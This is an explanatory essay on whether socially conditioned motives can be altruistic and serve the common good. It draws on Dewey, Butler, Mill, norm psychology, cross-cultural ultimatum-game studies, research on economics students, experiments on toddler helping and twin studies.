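# Social conditioning of values and acting for the common good

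## What does it mean to say that people's motives are socially shaped?

Social conditioning is the process by which reward, blame, example and teaching shape what people want and approve of. It happens to children praised for sharing toys, to army recruits and to hospital trainees. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about how much of human motivation is formed this way, and about what would follow for ethics if most of it were. Some are hopeful, because a society that shapes its members' motives can shape generous ones. Others reply that societies mostly produce loyal members, who can do outsiders a great deal of harm.

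### The argument and the counter-argument

The hopeful case comes down to five steps.

- A1. Most human motives come from social conditioning.
- A2. Selfishness is therefore not people's natural starting point.
- A3. What conditioning has formed, it can form differently, so parents, teachers and institutions can instil concern for others.
- A4. A person's intelligence works for the aims that conditioning has given them. (Reasoning ability of this kind is *conditioned intelligence*.)
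- A5. So people with a suitable upbringing can use their intelligence for the common good.

The critics accept a good deal of this and end up somewhere else.

- C1. People get their conditioning from particular groups, such as a family, a nation, a church or a class.
- C2. Those groups teach loyalty to themselves.
- C3. A person's intelligence works for the aims that conditioning has given them.
- C4. More intelligence therefore makes a person a more efficient *partisan*, someone whose effort and reasoning serve one group's side in a conflict.
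- C5. So conditioning, even where it makes people unselfish, does not usually lead them to act for the common good.

The American philosopher John Dewey defended a version of A2 in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). On the other side, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr used the term *group egoism* for a group's pursuit of its own interest, which may draw on its members' unselfishness.

A4 and C3 are the same premise, that the aims intelligence serves come from somewhere else. The two sides disagree about what those aims are likely to be. Anyone who thinks reasoning can also correct a person's aims has grounds to reject this premise, and without it neither side's conclusion follows from its argument as it stands.

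A5 and C5 could both be true, because A5 is about what is possible and C5 is about what usually happens. For them to conflict, the hopeful side would have to describe an upbringing that actual societies could provide, or the critics would have to show that loyalty to one's own group is not just a failing of the societies we know.

### Egoism, altruism and desires that are neither

A2 mentions selfishness, which needs defining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes what it calls the standard account, which rests on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Suppose a woman wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief make her want to go to Main Street. This new desire is *instrumental*, because she has it only as a way to get something else. If she hears that the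 bar has closed, she will no longer want to go there. Her desire for the espresso may be instrumental too, if she only wants to stay awake for a meeting. But the chain of desires has to end somewhere, or it would run in a circle or go back forever. It ends with an *ultimate desire*, which is a desire for something for its own sake.

*Psychological egoism* is the claim that every ultimate desire a person has is for their own good. A psychological egoist can accept that people constantly help each other, but holds that they ultimately do it for pleasure, reputation or a clear conscience. *Psychological altruism* is the claim that some ultimate desires are for another's good. A single exception refutes egoism, and altruism is true even if people only occasionally care about others for the others' sake.

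Both are claims about which desires people have, not about which desires come first. A person could begin life entirely selfish and learn to care about others for their own sake, in which case egoism would be false of the adult. Or conditioning could shape nearly all of people's motives and leave them wanting only money and applause. Whether motives are learned is therefore a separate question from whether they are selfish, and A2 comes close to conflating the two.

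The word "altruism" has other uses that can cause confusion here. In biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness (roughly, the number of its descendants) and raises another's, which doesn't require a mind. Parents who love their children for the children's sake are psychological altruists, but caring for their children is usually not altruistic in the biological sense, because it raises the parents' own fitness. Some moral philosophers use the word even more broadly, for any willingness to take the moral point of view. This is too broad on the standard account, because a person can be motivated by morality without being motivated by anyone's welfare.

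Many desires are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Bishop Joseph Butler gave the early example of revenge in 1726. A man who spends his savings on a lawsuit to ruin a rival wants the rival to suffer, and he may know that the suit is bad for himself. Other examples are the desires to do one's duty, to obey God's commandments, and to see great works of art preserved. If people have ultimate desires like these, egoism is false, but altruism could be false too.

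Duty is the motive most relevant to social conditioning. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, define a norm as a rule that marks actions as required, permissible or forbidden, whether or not any law or institution backs it. They argue that people comply with norms as ultimate ends, not only for what they expect to gain. A *norm-following motive* is an ultimate desire to comply with a rule learned from one's culture. It is neither egoistic nor altruistic as such, even when the rule requires helping someone.

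Social conditioning may instil attachment to rules more than care for the people they protect, because parents and teachers reward and blame conduct, which is what rules govern. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who spent decades testing egoistic explanations of why people help, wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence either way on whether upholding a moral principle is ever an ultimate goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that moral principles are only a small part of the problem, since any of the countless rules in human cultures might produce a desire to comply. Defenders of altruism have not begun to rule out such desires as explanations of why people help.

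### Conditioning and internalization

There is a fair amount of evidence for A1 when it comes to social rules. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of the Malaysian rain forest, who forbid hitting, fighting and even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who accept violence as a way to settle quarrels and admire men for bravado in fights. Such differences appear early. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that much of the variation among adults in norms of fairness and cooperation was already present by age nine. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared children and adults in Hyde Park, Illinois, and Bhubaneswar, India, and found most of the moral differences in place by age seven. Children pick up much of this without being taught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), researchers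 think that people tend to copy what most others around them do and what successful, high-status people do.

The same evidence also limits A1. Most societies prohibit some forms of killing and assault, and most promote sharing and reciprocity in some circumstances, so the rules vary only within limits. Sripada and Stich think that the mental machinery for acquiring norms is innate and only the content is local. The psychologist Celia Heyes disagrees, and argues that culture builds part of the machinery as well. Hunger, fear and a child's attachment to its parents are also motives, and variation in norms is not evidence that society creates them. A1 is safer as a claim about what people approve of and the aims they build on such drives than as a claim about everything they want.

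Conditioning can also leave a person's ultimate desires untouched. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, gives the example of a driver who loves speed but stays under a limit of 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket. She speeds up if the limit rises to 80 or if she knows a stretch of road has no police. Reward and punishment have shaped her behaviour, but she has no other motive to follow the rule. *Internalization* is the process by which people come to follow a rule for its own sake after others first enforced it. A driver who had internalized the limit would feel motivated to obey it even where she knew there were no police.

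The economist Robert Frank collected everyday cases that look like this, such as a customer who tips at a highway restaurant he will never visit again. In laboratory games, many people likewise cooperate with an anonymous stranger they will never meet again, although they would earn more by refusing. These games are better evidence against pure self-interest than for internalization, since a player might simply wish the stranger well.

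People can internalize a rule and still sometimes break it. A customer who feels that he ought to tip 20 per cent may still keep the money. At the other extreme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites suicide bombers as people in whom a norm overpowers the instinct for self-preservation, so an internalized motive can be very strong without being kind.

### Two senses of the common good

A5 and C5 both end with the common good, a phrase writers use in two senses. In the first, the common good belongs to a community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes it as a good internal to a social relationship, consisting of the shared facilities and interests that people owe it to one another to look after because they belong to the same community. Academic freedom is part of a university's common good, and the usual list for a liberal democracy includes roads,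 courts, clean air and national defence. Many philosophers in this tradition hold that citizens must sometimes give up a career, or even risk their lives, for the common good.

In the second sense, the common good is the welfare of everyone affected, and nobody's welfare counts for more because of the group they belong to. The clearest example is classical utilitarianism, which judges an act by the pleasures and pains of all sentient creatures. Such a theory can require parents to act against their own child's interest for the sake of strangers, which is one reason many people find it hard to accept.

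Definitions of the common good often fail to distinguish the good of one group from the good of everyone. Santa Clara University's *The Common Good* quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who defined it as "certain general conditions that are...equally to everyone's advantage". Which conditions qualify depends on who counts as "everyone". National defence, for example, may benefit all of a country's citizens while threatening the country next door.

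The two senses can also support each other. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wanted citizens to take an active interest in their own community's affairs because he thought this was best for people's welfare overall. On that view, the good of all can justify a local loyalty, but only where the loyalty actually serves it. From here on, "the common good" means the welfare of everyone affected, unless a writer clearly means the good of one community. That broader meaning is the harder standard for A5 to meet and the one the critics have in mind.

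### Origin, content and scope

Any motive raises three separate questions: where it came from (its *origin*), what it aims at (its *content*), and whom it covers (its *scope*). In *The Ways of Altruism*, the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz separate origin from content by sorting desires to help according to whether they arose for the helper's own sake or for the sake of others. Scope needs adding because a desire for "another's good" may extend to one other person or to all others.

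A soldier stays behind at a bridge to hold off an attack while the rest of his platoon escapes, and he dies there. We can compare him with a nurse who gives a tenth of her salary each year for mosquito nets in a country she will never visit.

A soldier's motives and a nurse's may both come largely from social conditioning. The army drilled the soldier, told him stories of men who held their ground, and made desertion shameful. The nurse grew up in a church where everyone gave a tenth of their income and people thought well of those who gave more.

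The content of these motives is harder to establish. The soldier may have wanted his friends to live, which is an altruistic desire. He may have wanted to keep the rule that nobody abandons a comrade, which is norm-following, or he may have dreaded being known as a coward. His death doesn't show which motive he had, since an internalized rule can be stronger than the wish to survive. The nurse may want children to escape malaria, want to keep her church's rule, or enjoy the esteem she receives. Even an observer who knew everything about their training would not know which of these motives they had.

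The two differ sharply in scope. The soldier's concern extends to his platoon and perhaps his country, but not to the men attacking the bridge or the civilians on their side of it. The nurse's concern extends to people who belong to none of her groups. Yet the soldier made the greater sacrifice, since he gave up his life and she gives up a tenth of her pay. So how unselfish a person is can differ greatly from how widely their concern extends.

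One way to test how far a motive extends is to imagine that acting on it harms other people. Suppose the soldier's army is invading a peaceful neighbour. If he would still hold the bridge, then any good his courage does for people in general depends on which army he happened to join. Suppose the nurse learns that people downstream are fishing with the nets and emptying a river that another village depends on. If this doesn't trouble her, her concern was for the distant strangers she chose to help, who are a wider group than a platoon but still not everyone affected.

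The hopeful argument has a gap because claims about the origin of motives don't settle their content or scope. A1 and A2 concern only origin. A3 adds a claim about content, that people will care about others, but doesn't specify which others. A5 requires both content and scope, because a motive to act for everyone's good has to aim at people's welfare and cover all of them. Even a complete proof that society forms every motive would leave A5 unproved, because the same general kind of training produced both the nurse and the soldier. The critics can't rely on origin either. C1 may well be true, and people may learn all their values inside particular groups, but the nurse learned hers in one particular church and gives money to people outside it. The critics' argument therefore depends on C2, a factual claim about what groups usually teach.

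## If motives are learned, is selfishness still the default?

Even if social conditioning forms most human motives, selfishness could still be people's natural starting point, because the motives that nature supplies may be the selfish ones. If society instead forms every motive, people learn both selfishness and generosity, and children begin with no leaning toward either. The influence of conditioning therefore doesn't show that people naturally lean toward concern for others, and the claim that selfishness is not their starting point needs separate evidence.

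### Three meanings of "default"

"Default" can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence. A motive is *inborn* if people have it without any social training. It is *automatic* if people act on it when they don't stop to think. It is *usual* if it explains most of what people in a given society do.

A response can be automatic, common or inborn without being all three. Literate adults can't look at a street sign without reading it, but they had to learn to read, so a response can be automatic without being inborn. During a famine, hoarding may become common even among people who have to overcome strong scruples to do it. An inborn tendency may be hard to find in adults if their upbringing suppressed it early enough.

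A2 is a claim about what is inborn. Much of the evidence people cite for or against it concerns the other two meanings, because most of it comes from adults. Evidence from adults bears on A2 only with an argument about where their habits came from.

### Acting as a self and acting for oneself

Some writers think selfishness must be the default in every sense because they believe every act is selfish. Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, traced this belief to faulty reasoning in four steps.

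1. Most of what animals do helps to keep them alive. Otherwise they would die out.
2. Theorists turn this result into a cause. They posit an instinct of self-preservation that drives breathing, digestion, defence and the search for food.
3. They extend the instinct to conscious action and call it self-love.
4. They reinterpret every apparently generous act as self-love in disguise.

Dewey accepted the first step and rejected the second. He thought people make the same error when they argue directly about human motives. Every act is somebody's act, and a successful act satisfies some disposition of the person who does it. Both statements are trivially true, and neither supports what he called "the fiction of acting always for self". The emperor Nero and the philanthropist George Peabody both got satisfaction from their very different acts, but that is no reason to think they wanted the same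 thing.

Dewey asked why clever people fell for such a simple mistake, and blamed the belief that each person has a single, finished self for whose benefit they act. He thought that a self is always in the making and can contain inconsistent dispositions, so that even a Nero might sometimes be kind. (His friend George Herbert Mead went further and held that people acquire a self only through dealings with others.)

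Bishop Butler had attacked the claim that people act only from self-love almost two centuries earlier. His *Fifteen Sermons* separated self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour, each of which aims at some external thing. All of these are a person's own desires, and satisfying any of them brings that person pleasure. If this were enough to make a desire self-love, no possible creature could act from anything else, and we would learn nothing about human beings from the claim. We would also need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage from one who ruins himself to save a friend.

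Butler also tried to prove that people want things other than pleasure. He observed that eating food pleases us more than swallowing a stone would because we already have an appetite for food. He concluded that the appetite is for the food itself, not for the pleasure. In *Butler's Stone*, Tilley (2018) examined the best-known objection to this argument, made by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober's objection is that the pleasure may come after the desire, but the *expectation* of pleasure can come first and produce the desire. A man might start supporting a football team because he expects to enjoy caring about its results. Its victories please him only because he wants it to win, but he came to want this only because he was looking for enjoyment.

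Tilley agrees that Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism, the form of egoism on which people ultimately want only their own pleasure, but he thinks it undermines a popular argument for hedonism. People notice that getting what they want usually feels good, and infer that the good feeling was what they wanted. If Butler is right that fulfilling a desire often explains the pleasure, we should expect the good feeling whatever people ultimately want. We then need experiments such as Batson's to find out whether people who help others are really after something for themselves.

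Self-love, as Butler defined it, belongs to creatures that can reflect on their own interest, and a newborn can't. A hungry baby wants milk but has no plan for its own happiness, so strictly speaking nobody is born an egoist. This helps A2 less than it might seem to, because people often call someone selfish merely for having no regard for others, and a hungry baby gives no thought to who goes without.

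### Social habits mistaken for instincts

Dewey also thought that much of what looks like innate selfishness comes from particular social conditions. His first example was Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who considered fear the strongest natural human passion. Hobbes lived through a time of violent disorder and general distrust, and Dewey thought his theory described his contemporaries accurately but human nature poorly. The same mistake can also lead to too favorable a view of human nature. Eighteenth-century moralists treated benevolence as the source of all moral action, and Dewey connected their view with the breakdown of feudal barriers, which had brought people of different ranks together and made them feel responsible for each other's happiness.

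His next example was the supposed instinct to acquire wealth. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he denied that most successful businessmen care much about accumulation. They need a large stock of possessions to take part in modern business, but they enjoy the power, prestige and chase, much as a huntsman likes to bring home the fox's tail. He made a similar point about wages. Nobody assumes that inventors, artists or physicians work only for a reward. Factory workers need an inducement because their work is dull and they have no say in its purpose. Economists had mistaken this effect of factory conditions for human nature, and so assumed that people do useful work only for a reward.

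Dewey thought that children acquire the motives themselves in a similar way. One small child grabs food, and another, with as little thought, lets the others go first. Adults tell the first that he is greedy and the second that she is considerate. On Dewey's account, neither child had either motive until then. Each learns to see the act as others see it, and the thought of praise or blame then begins to guide what the child does. Of the impulses children start with, he wrote that "pugnacity and fear are no more native than are pity and sympathy."

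Dewey granted that people are born with a tendency to make things "mine", but thought that they can satisfy it by plundering, making friends or writing books, and that a man sometimes feels his ownership most when he gives something away. He did not expect reform to be easy, because he thought customs resist change more than instincts do. This is a problem for A3, since the adults who would have to raise children differently have the old customs themselves.

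A follower of Hobbes can reply that disorder exposes a fear that peaceful societies only keep under control. Dewey's historical examples can't settle this, because he and Hobbes would both expect people to be afraid in times of disorder. Comparing people who live under very different arrangements is a better test.

### Self-interest in fifteen small-scale societies

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues made such a comparison in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*. Twelve field researchers took economic games to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders, slash-and-burn gardeners and small farmers. In the ultimatum game, which they ran in every society, one player receives a sum of money and offers another player a share. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, but if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The 564 pairs played once, without knowing who their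 partner was, for a sum worth at least a day's wages. If everyone cared only about their own money, and everyone knew this, the second player would accept any offer, so the first would offer as little as possible.

In no society was this common. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the money, whereas the averages for university students usually lie between 40 and 45 per cent. These are the figures for six of the groups:

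| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma (Kenya) | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |

Players seem to have treated the games like situations they knew. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, the project's first report, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, describes how Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share out. Nearly all Aché players offered more than 40 per cent. The Au sometimes refused offers of more than half. In their society a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation, so people are wary of accepting one. When the researchers asked the Orma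 to contribute to a common fund, the players named the game after *harambee*, their custom of village collections for schools and roads, and put in 58 per cent of their money. The Machiguenga, who cooperate little outside the family, put in 22 per cent.

Average offers were higher in societies where people gained more by working with others outside the family and relied more on markets. Together, these two features accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict their offer. The correlation doesn't prove that markets or teamwork make people generous, because the study covered few societies and the researchers drew up the rankings themselves. But it fits Dewey's view much better than it fits the idea of a fixed instinct for gain.

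Some of the results do fit self-interest. In about half of the societies, players hardly ever refused an offer, much as a selfish person would behave. The people who made the offers may also have been generous out of caution. Their offers were mostly higher than would have earned them the most money, but Henrich and colleagues calculated that a selfish player who was very unsure which offers others would refuse might have offered as much. Players have no such reason for caution in the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse, but on average the Orma still gave away 31 per cent, the Tsimane 32 per cent and the Hadza 20 per cent.

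So people in these games do not usually act out of pure self-interest, and how far they depart from it varies with their society. It is harder to say whether people in all fifteen societies were willing to share because humans are born with some regard for others, or because every society has to teach its members to share.

### Economics students and the norm of self-interest

If society can train people to be generous, it should also be able to train them to be selfish. Economics courses can test this, because most undergraduate textbooks model people as caring only about their own gain. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but they got $1 each if both defected and $2 each if both cooperated. Over 267 games, economics majors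 defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. Men defected more often than women, and economics classes tend to have more men, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

In one version, the players could promise each other to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promise or find out who had broken it. The gap then nearly vanished, with defection rates of 28.6 per cent for economics majors and 25.9 per cent for the others. Most of the economics majors kept their word even though it cost them money.

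Frank and colleagues also surveyed American professors and found that 9.3 per cent of economists gave nothing to charity, compared with between 1.1 and 4.2 per cent in other groups of disciplines, although the economists reported slightly more hours of volunteering than average. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that games and questionnaires are a poor guide to real behaviour. They left apparently lost envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56 per cent and students in other classes 31 per cent, though the experiment was small.

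Even where economics students behave more selfishly, their courses may not be the cause, since selfish people may be more likely to choose the subject. Frey and Meier (2003) studied real donations by students at the University of Zurich to funds for other students. According to the news site Quartz, 71 per cent of new economics students contributed before their first lecture, compared with 75 per cent of other new students. Frey and Meier concluded that business students were more selfish than average because of who enrolled, not what they learned.

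Ifcher and Zarghamee describe the best way to separate selection from training, which is to test economics students and a comparison group at the start of their studies and again later. A gap at the start is due to selection, and only a difference in how much the groups change counts as an effect of training.

Studies of this kind disagree. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) found no discernible effect of intermediate microeconomics on students' self-interest. It tested 207 students in Massachusetts, some taking economics and others nutrition, at the beginning and end of a semester. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, and the two groups then changed by similar amounts (Girardi, 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students through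 a degree in business and economics and found that they became less prosocial than comparable students, with the younger ones changing more. A semester may be too short to produce such a change. But a degree also brings new friends and career plans, so the longer study is better evidence that a social environment can increase selfishness than that economic theory can.

Training may also alter what students expect of other people. In a survey of more than 500 students, Espín and colleagues found that, from their first year on, economics students described themselves as more self-interested than other students did. But only senior economics students were more likely than other students to think that people would be unwilling to work if unemployment benefits rose.

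The psychologist Dale Miller argued in *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999) that expecting people to be selfish helps to make them act selfishly. In a study by Miller and Rebecca Ratner, 63 per cent of students said they would give blood for nothing and 73 per cent said they would do it for $15. Other students guessed 33 and 62 per cent, greatly overestimating how much the money would matter. Miller thought that Americans who expect people to be selfish feel awkward about acting for a cause in which they have no stake. Some hold back, and others give selfish reasons for their kindness, like volunteers who say that the work gets them out of the house. Both responses make people look more selfish to everyone else. If Miller is right, selfishness could become the usual motive in a society partly because people believe it already is.

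Selection, meanwhile, is no evidence that some people are born selfish. New students arrive at university with some eighteen years of upbringing behind them.

### Do people cooperate when they don't stop to think?

Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned* describes a 2012 study in which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak analysed ten experiments to find out whether people's first impulse is to be selfish or to cooperate. In most of the experiments, four people played a game in which they could keep their money or put it into a pool that the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. People who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time, and people whom the experimenters hurried gave more than people who had to wait. Rand and his colleagues concluded that the first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes people more selfish.

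The time-pressure experiment did not replicate well. In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues reported on 21 laboratories that had repeated it. Across all participants, those who were hurried gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. When the analysis included only people who obeyed the time limits, as the original study's had, hurried participants gave about 10 points more. But roughly two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. Those who met it may have already decided to give, so excluding the rest undoes the random assignment on which the experiment depends. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments in 2020 and found a small overall effect of intuition, which disappeared when they excluded the experiments that had asked people to rely on their emotions.

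Even a stronger result would not have shown that cooperation is inborn. Rand explains quick cooperation as a habit people bring from daily life, where it usually benefits them. He and Alexander Peysakhovich had people play prisoner's dilemmas for about twenty minutes. Some played games that lasted eight rounds on average, which made cooperation worthwhile, and others played games that averaged a single round. The first group then gave significantly more in a different game. If twenty minutes of practice can change how people respond, their response is at least partly learned. This gives A3 some support, although nobody knows whether the effect of such brief practice lasts.

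### What is there before training?

In *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961), the sociologist Dennis Wrong accused his colleagues of forgetting people's underlying drives and assuming that they simply absorb their society's norms and want approval above all. He distinguished two meanings of "socialization". One is becoming human through dealings with others, which happens to everyone. The other is being moulded to the norms of a particular culture, which is never complete. Wrong drew on Freud, for whom drives such as sexual desire persist after people have internalized the rules against them, producing guilt rather than obedience.

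This is a good objection to the claim that all motives are learned, but it doesn't support the claim that people are naturally selfish, and Wrong didn't say it did. People can also resist training in cruelty, like a recruit who can't bring himself to shoot a prisoner.

Toddlers have had less training than anyone else who can take part in an experiment on helping. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged eighteen months. An adult the children hardly knew would drop a marker and fail to reach it, or bump into a closed cabinet with his arms full. In a control condition, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. He offered no reward or thanks. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They helped much more often when he seemed to need help than when he didn't.

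Audun Dahl and colleagues encouraged and praised some infants for helping, but not others. Among infants younger than fifteen months, those who were encouraged and praised helped twice as often, and they went on helping more for several trials after the adults had stopped. Older infants helped about equally often either way. Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers were eighteen months old, so adults may well have encouraged them to help at home in the months before the experiment. Even so, encouragement can only strengthen helping that a child is able and inclined to do, and how quickly infants respond to it suggests that they have no strong impulse against helping.

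Picking up a marker takes a toddler little effort, but children are less generous when they have to give something up. Ernst Fehr and colleagues let Swiss children either keep two sweets or split them equally with another child. Only 8.7 per cent of three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 45 per cent of seven- and eight-year-olds. Henrich and colleagues also cite experiments in which children start out playing selfishly and become fairer until they are about 22.

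Very young children therefore seem both ready to help and strongly attached to their own treats, which is roughly the mixture Dewey expected. The evidence supports A2 if it means that children don't start out *only* selfish. But the three-year-olds' behavior is evidence against the stronger claim that children would never put themselves first unless someone taught them to.

### What twin studies measure

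Research on twins seems to threaten A1 itself, and with it the hope of teaching people to care. Identical twins have virtually all their genes in common, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers measure how closely each kind of twin pair agrees on some trait, and express this as a correlation, *r*. In the simplest method they then divide the variation between people into three parts:

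- genetic differences: 2 × (*r* identical − *r* fraternal)
- shared upbringing, meaning whatever makes children of the same family alike: (2 × *r* fraternal) − *r* identical
- everything else, including errors of measurement: 1 − *r* identical

Philippe Rushton and colleagues (1986) gave 573 pairs of adult twins a questionnaire about altruistic acts. Scores correlated at 0.53 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. From these correlations, the estimated share of the variation is 0.56 for genes, −0.03 (effectively zero) for shared upbringing, and 0.47 for everything else. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins and found that shared upbringing accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in helpful behaviour at age two but only 3 per cent at age seven.

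People may owe much of their concern for others to society even if shared upbringing explains few of the differences between them. Twin studies divide up the differences between people in one population, so they cannot detect a cause that affects everyone equally. Nearly all children who grow up in Denmark speak Danish. They learn it entirely from other people, but a twin study would not show this because they hardly differ in which language they speak. Likewise, if every family in a country were equally good at teaching its children to share, the children would owe the habit to their upbringing, but shared upbringing would explain none of the differences in how much they share. A twin study of the Machiguenga alone could not explain why they offer half as much as the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who made the highest offers of the fifteen societies.

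Social influences can also appear in the other two parts. Friends, teachers and regiments differ between twins from the same family, so their effects fall under "everything else". Some social effects count as genetic. A child with a sunny temperament may get more affection and praise, and so become more helpful. Identical twins would tend to share this experience, and the calculation would attribute its effect to their genes.

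The twin results make one version of A3 less plausible. Within a single country, ordinary differences between homes seem to explain little of why some people are kinder than others, so parents may have less power than they hope to make their child kinder than the child next door. The results don't show what would happen if a whole society changed what it taught. They also don't show whether people are born kind or selfish, because genes could account for most of the differences in kindness in a population whose members were all born fairly kind, or all born fairly selfish.

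## Is a motive instilled by reward and blame selfish underneath?

Suppose a three-year-old begins to share her sweets because her parents praise her when she does and look disappointed when she doesn't. An egoist can accept this story and argue that the training worked only because she already wanted praise and hated disappointing people, so her parents merely taught her a new way to get something for herself. On this view, if all concern for others began like this, parents could still raise helpful children, but the children's ultimate aim would be their own benefit.

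The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed a general form of this reasoning in *Psychological Egoism*. The egoist observes that most people behave well only when they can see "something in it for them", so parents and teachers rely on rewards and penalties. In doing so, they seem to assume, as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham did, that people always seek their own pleasure and avoid their own pain. Feinberg objected that egoists offer a scientific theory of human motives without the experiments and surveys it needs.

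The egoist's argument also assumes too readily that the motive at the start of training remains at the end. A boy who practises the piano only because his teacher bribes him with chocolate may, twenty years later, play because he loves the music. The egoist has to show that the man is still, in some sense, playing for the original reward.

### Slote's argument from learning theory

The philosopher Michael Slote looked for the missing evidence in psychology. His four-step argument in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964) draws on behaviourists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, who explained people's motives by their history of rewards.

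1. People are born with a few basic drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and these drives are selfish.
2. Every other motive grows out of the basic drives through reinforcement, in which a reward makes a response more likely to recur.
3. The later motives never become independent of the basic ones. (Psychologists call such independence *functional autonomy*.)
4. So concern for others, like everything else people learn to want, continues to rest on selfish drives.

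According to this theory, the girl with the sweets came to want smiles because, as a baby, she got milk and warmth from a smiling mother. Later she came to want to share because her mother smiled when she did. If smiles never again came with any comfort, she would eventually stop caring about them, and then about sharing.

Without step 3, the argument would describe only how her motive began. Because psychologists were still arguing about these theories, Slote claimed only that egoism may well have a basis in fact.

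Step 1 is open to Butler's objection that hunger is a desire for food and not for one's own happiness, but the bigger problem is that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A man's love for his wife might fade if she treated him with contempt for ten years, but that doesn't mean he loves her in order to be treated well. An instrumental desire, like the wish to go to the espresso bar, depends on a belief about what satisfying it will bring. Reinforcement doesn't require such a belief, since a hug may strengthen a girl's wish to comfort her brother even if it never occurs to her that comforting him will earn her a hug. Her wish would then be an ultimate desire for as long as it lasted, even if it would die out without hugs.

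Step 3 would still matter to anyone who hopes to teach concern for others. If it were true, raising children to be generous would not be enough, because a society would have to keep rewarding generosity in adults.

### How people come to want money and virtue for themselves

A century before Slote, Mill described in *Utilitarianism* (1863) how something people first want as a means can become something they want for its own sake. His main example was money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, but because it helps them satisfy so many other desires, they come to associate it with pleasure and eventually want it for itself. Some people would rather own money than spend it, and their desire for it keeps growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade.

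Mill thought that people come to love virtue in the same way. A child has no original desire to be good, and behaves well to gain pleasure and especially to avoid pain. By association, the child may come to want virtue for its own sake, as intensely as anyone wants anything. Once acting on that desire is a habit, a person of settled character carries out a purpose without thinking of the pleasure in it, and persists even when the pleasure has faded or the pain outweighs it. Mill therefore advised educators to start by making people think of doing right as pleasant and doing wrong as painful, and to continue until habit makes good conduct reliable.

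This looks like a clear case of functional autonomy, but Mill also believed that people desire only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He reconciled these claims by saying that money and virtue become *parts* of a person's happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), on the grounds that coins are not feelings and so can't be part of anyone's pleasure. He accused Mill of having "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which Mill's whole theory depended.

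Moore was right that Mill had to choose between two accounts of the miser. In the first, the miser wants the pleasant feeling of owning coins. The coins are then still a means, and by the same reasoning a virtuous woman wants the pleasant feeling of being virtuous, as the egoist suspects. In the second, the miser wants the coins themselves, and owning them pleases him because he wanted them. He then has an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure. Mill's own description of people who stick to a purpose after the pleasure has gone is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only ever wanted the pleasure.

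Even so, coming to want something for its own sake doesn't make the desire unselfish. A miser who wants money for its own sake still wants it for himself. Mill saw that the same process produces the love of money, power and fame, which often makes people harmful to their neighbours, and the love of virtue, which makes them a blessing.

Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, gives two simpler examples. Tom is a teenager who goes for a long run every day because he hopes to make the Olympic team. Years later he knows he will never be fast enough and doesn't think running will get him anything else he wants, but he still wants to run. As a child, Emma obeys her community's moral rules because she believes God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she no longer expects punishment from God or anyone else, but she still wants to follow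 some of the rules. Stich suspects such cases are common, since otherwise our minds would have to keep a record of the belief behind every instrumental desire and delete the desire whenever the belief changed.

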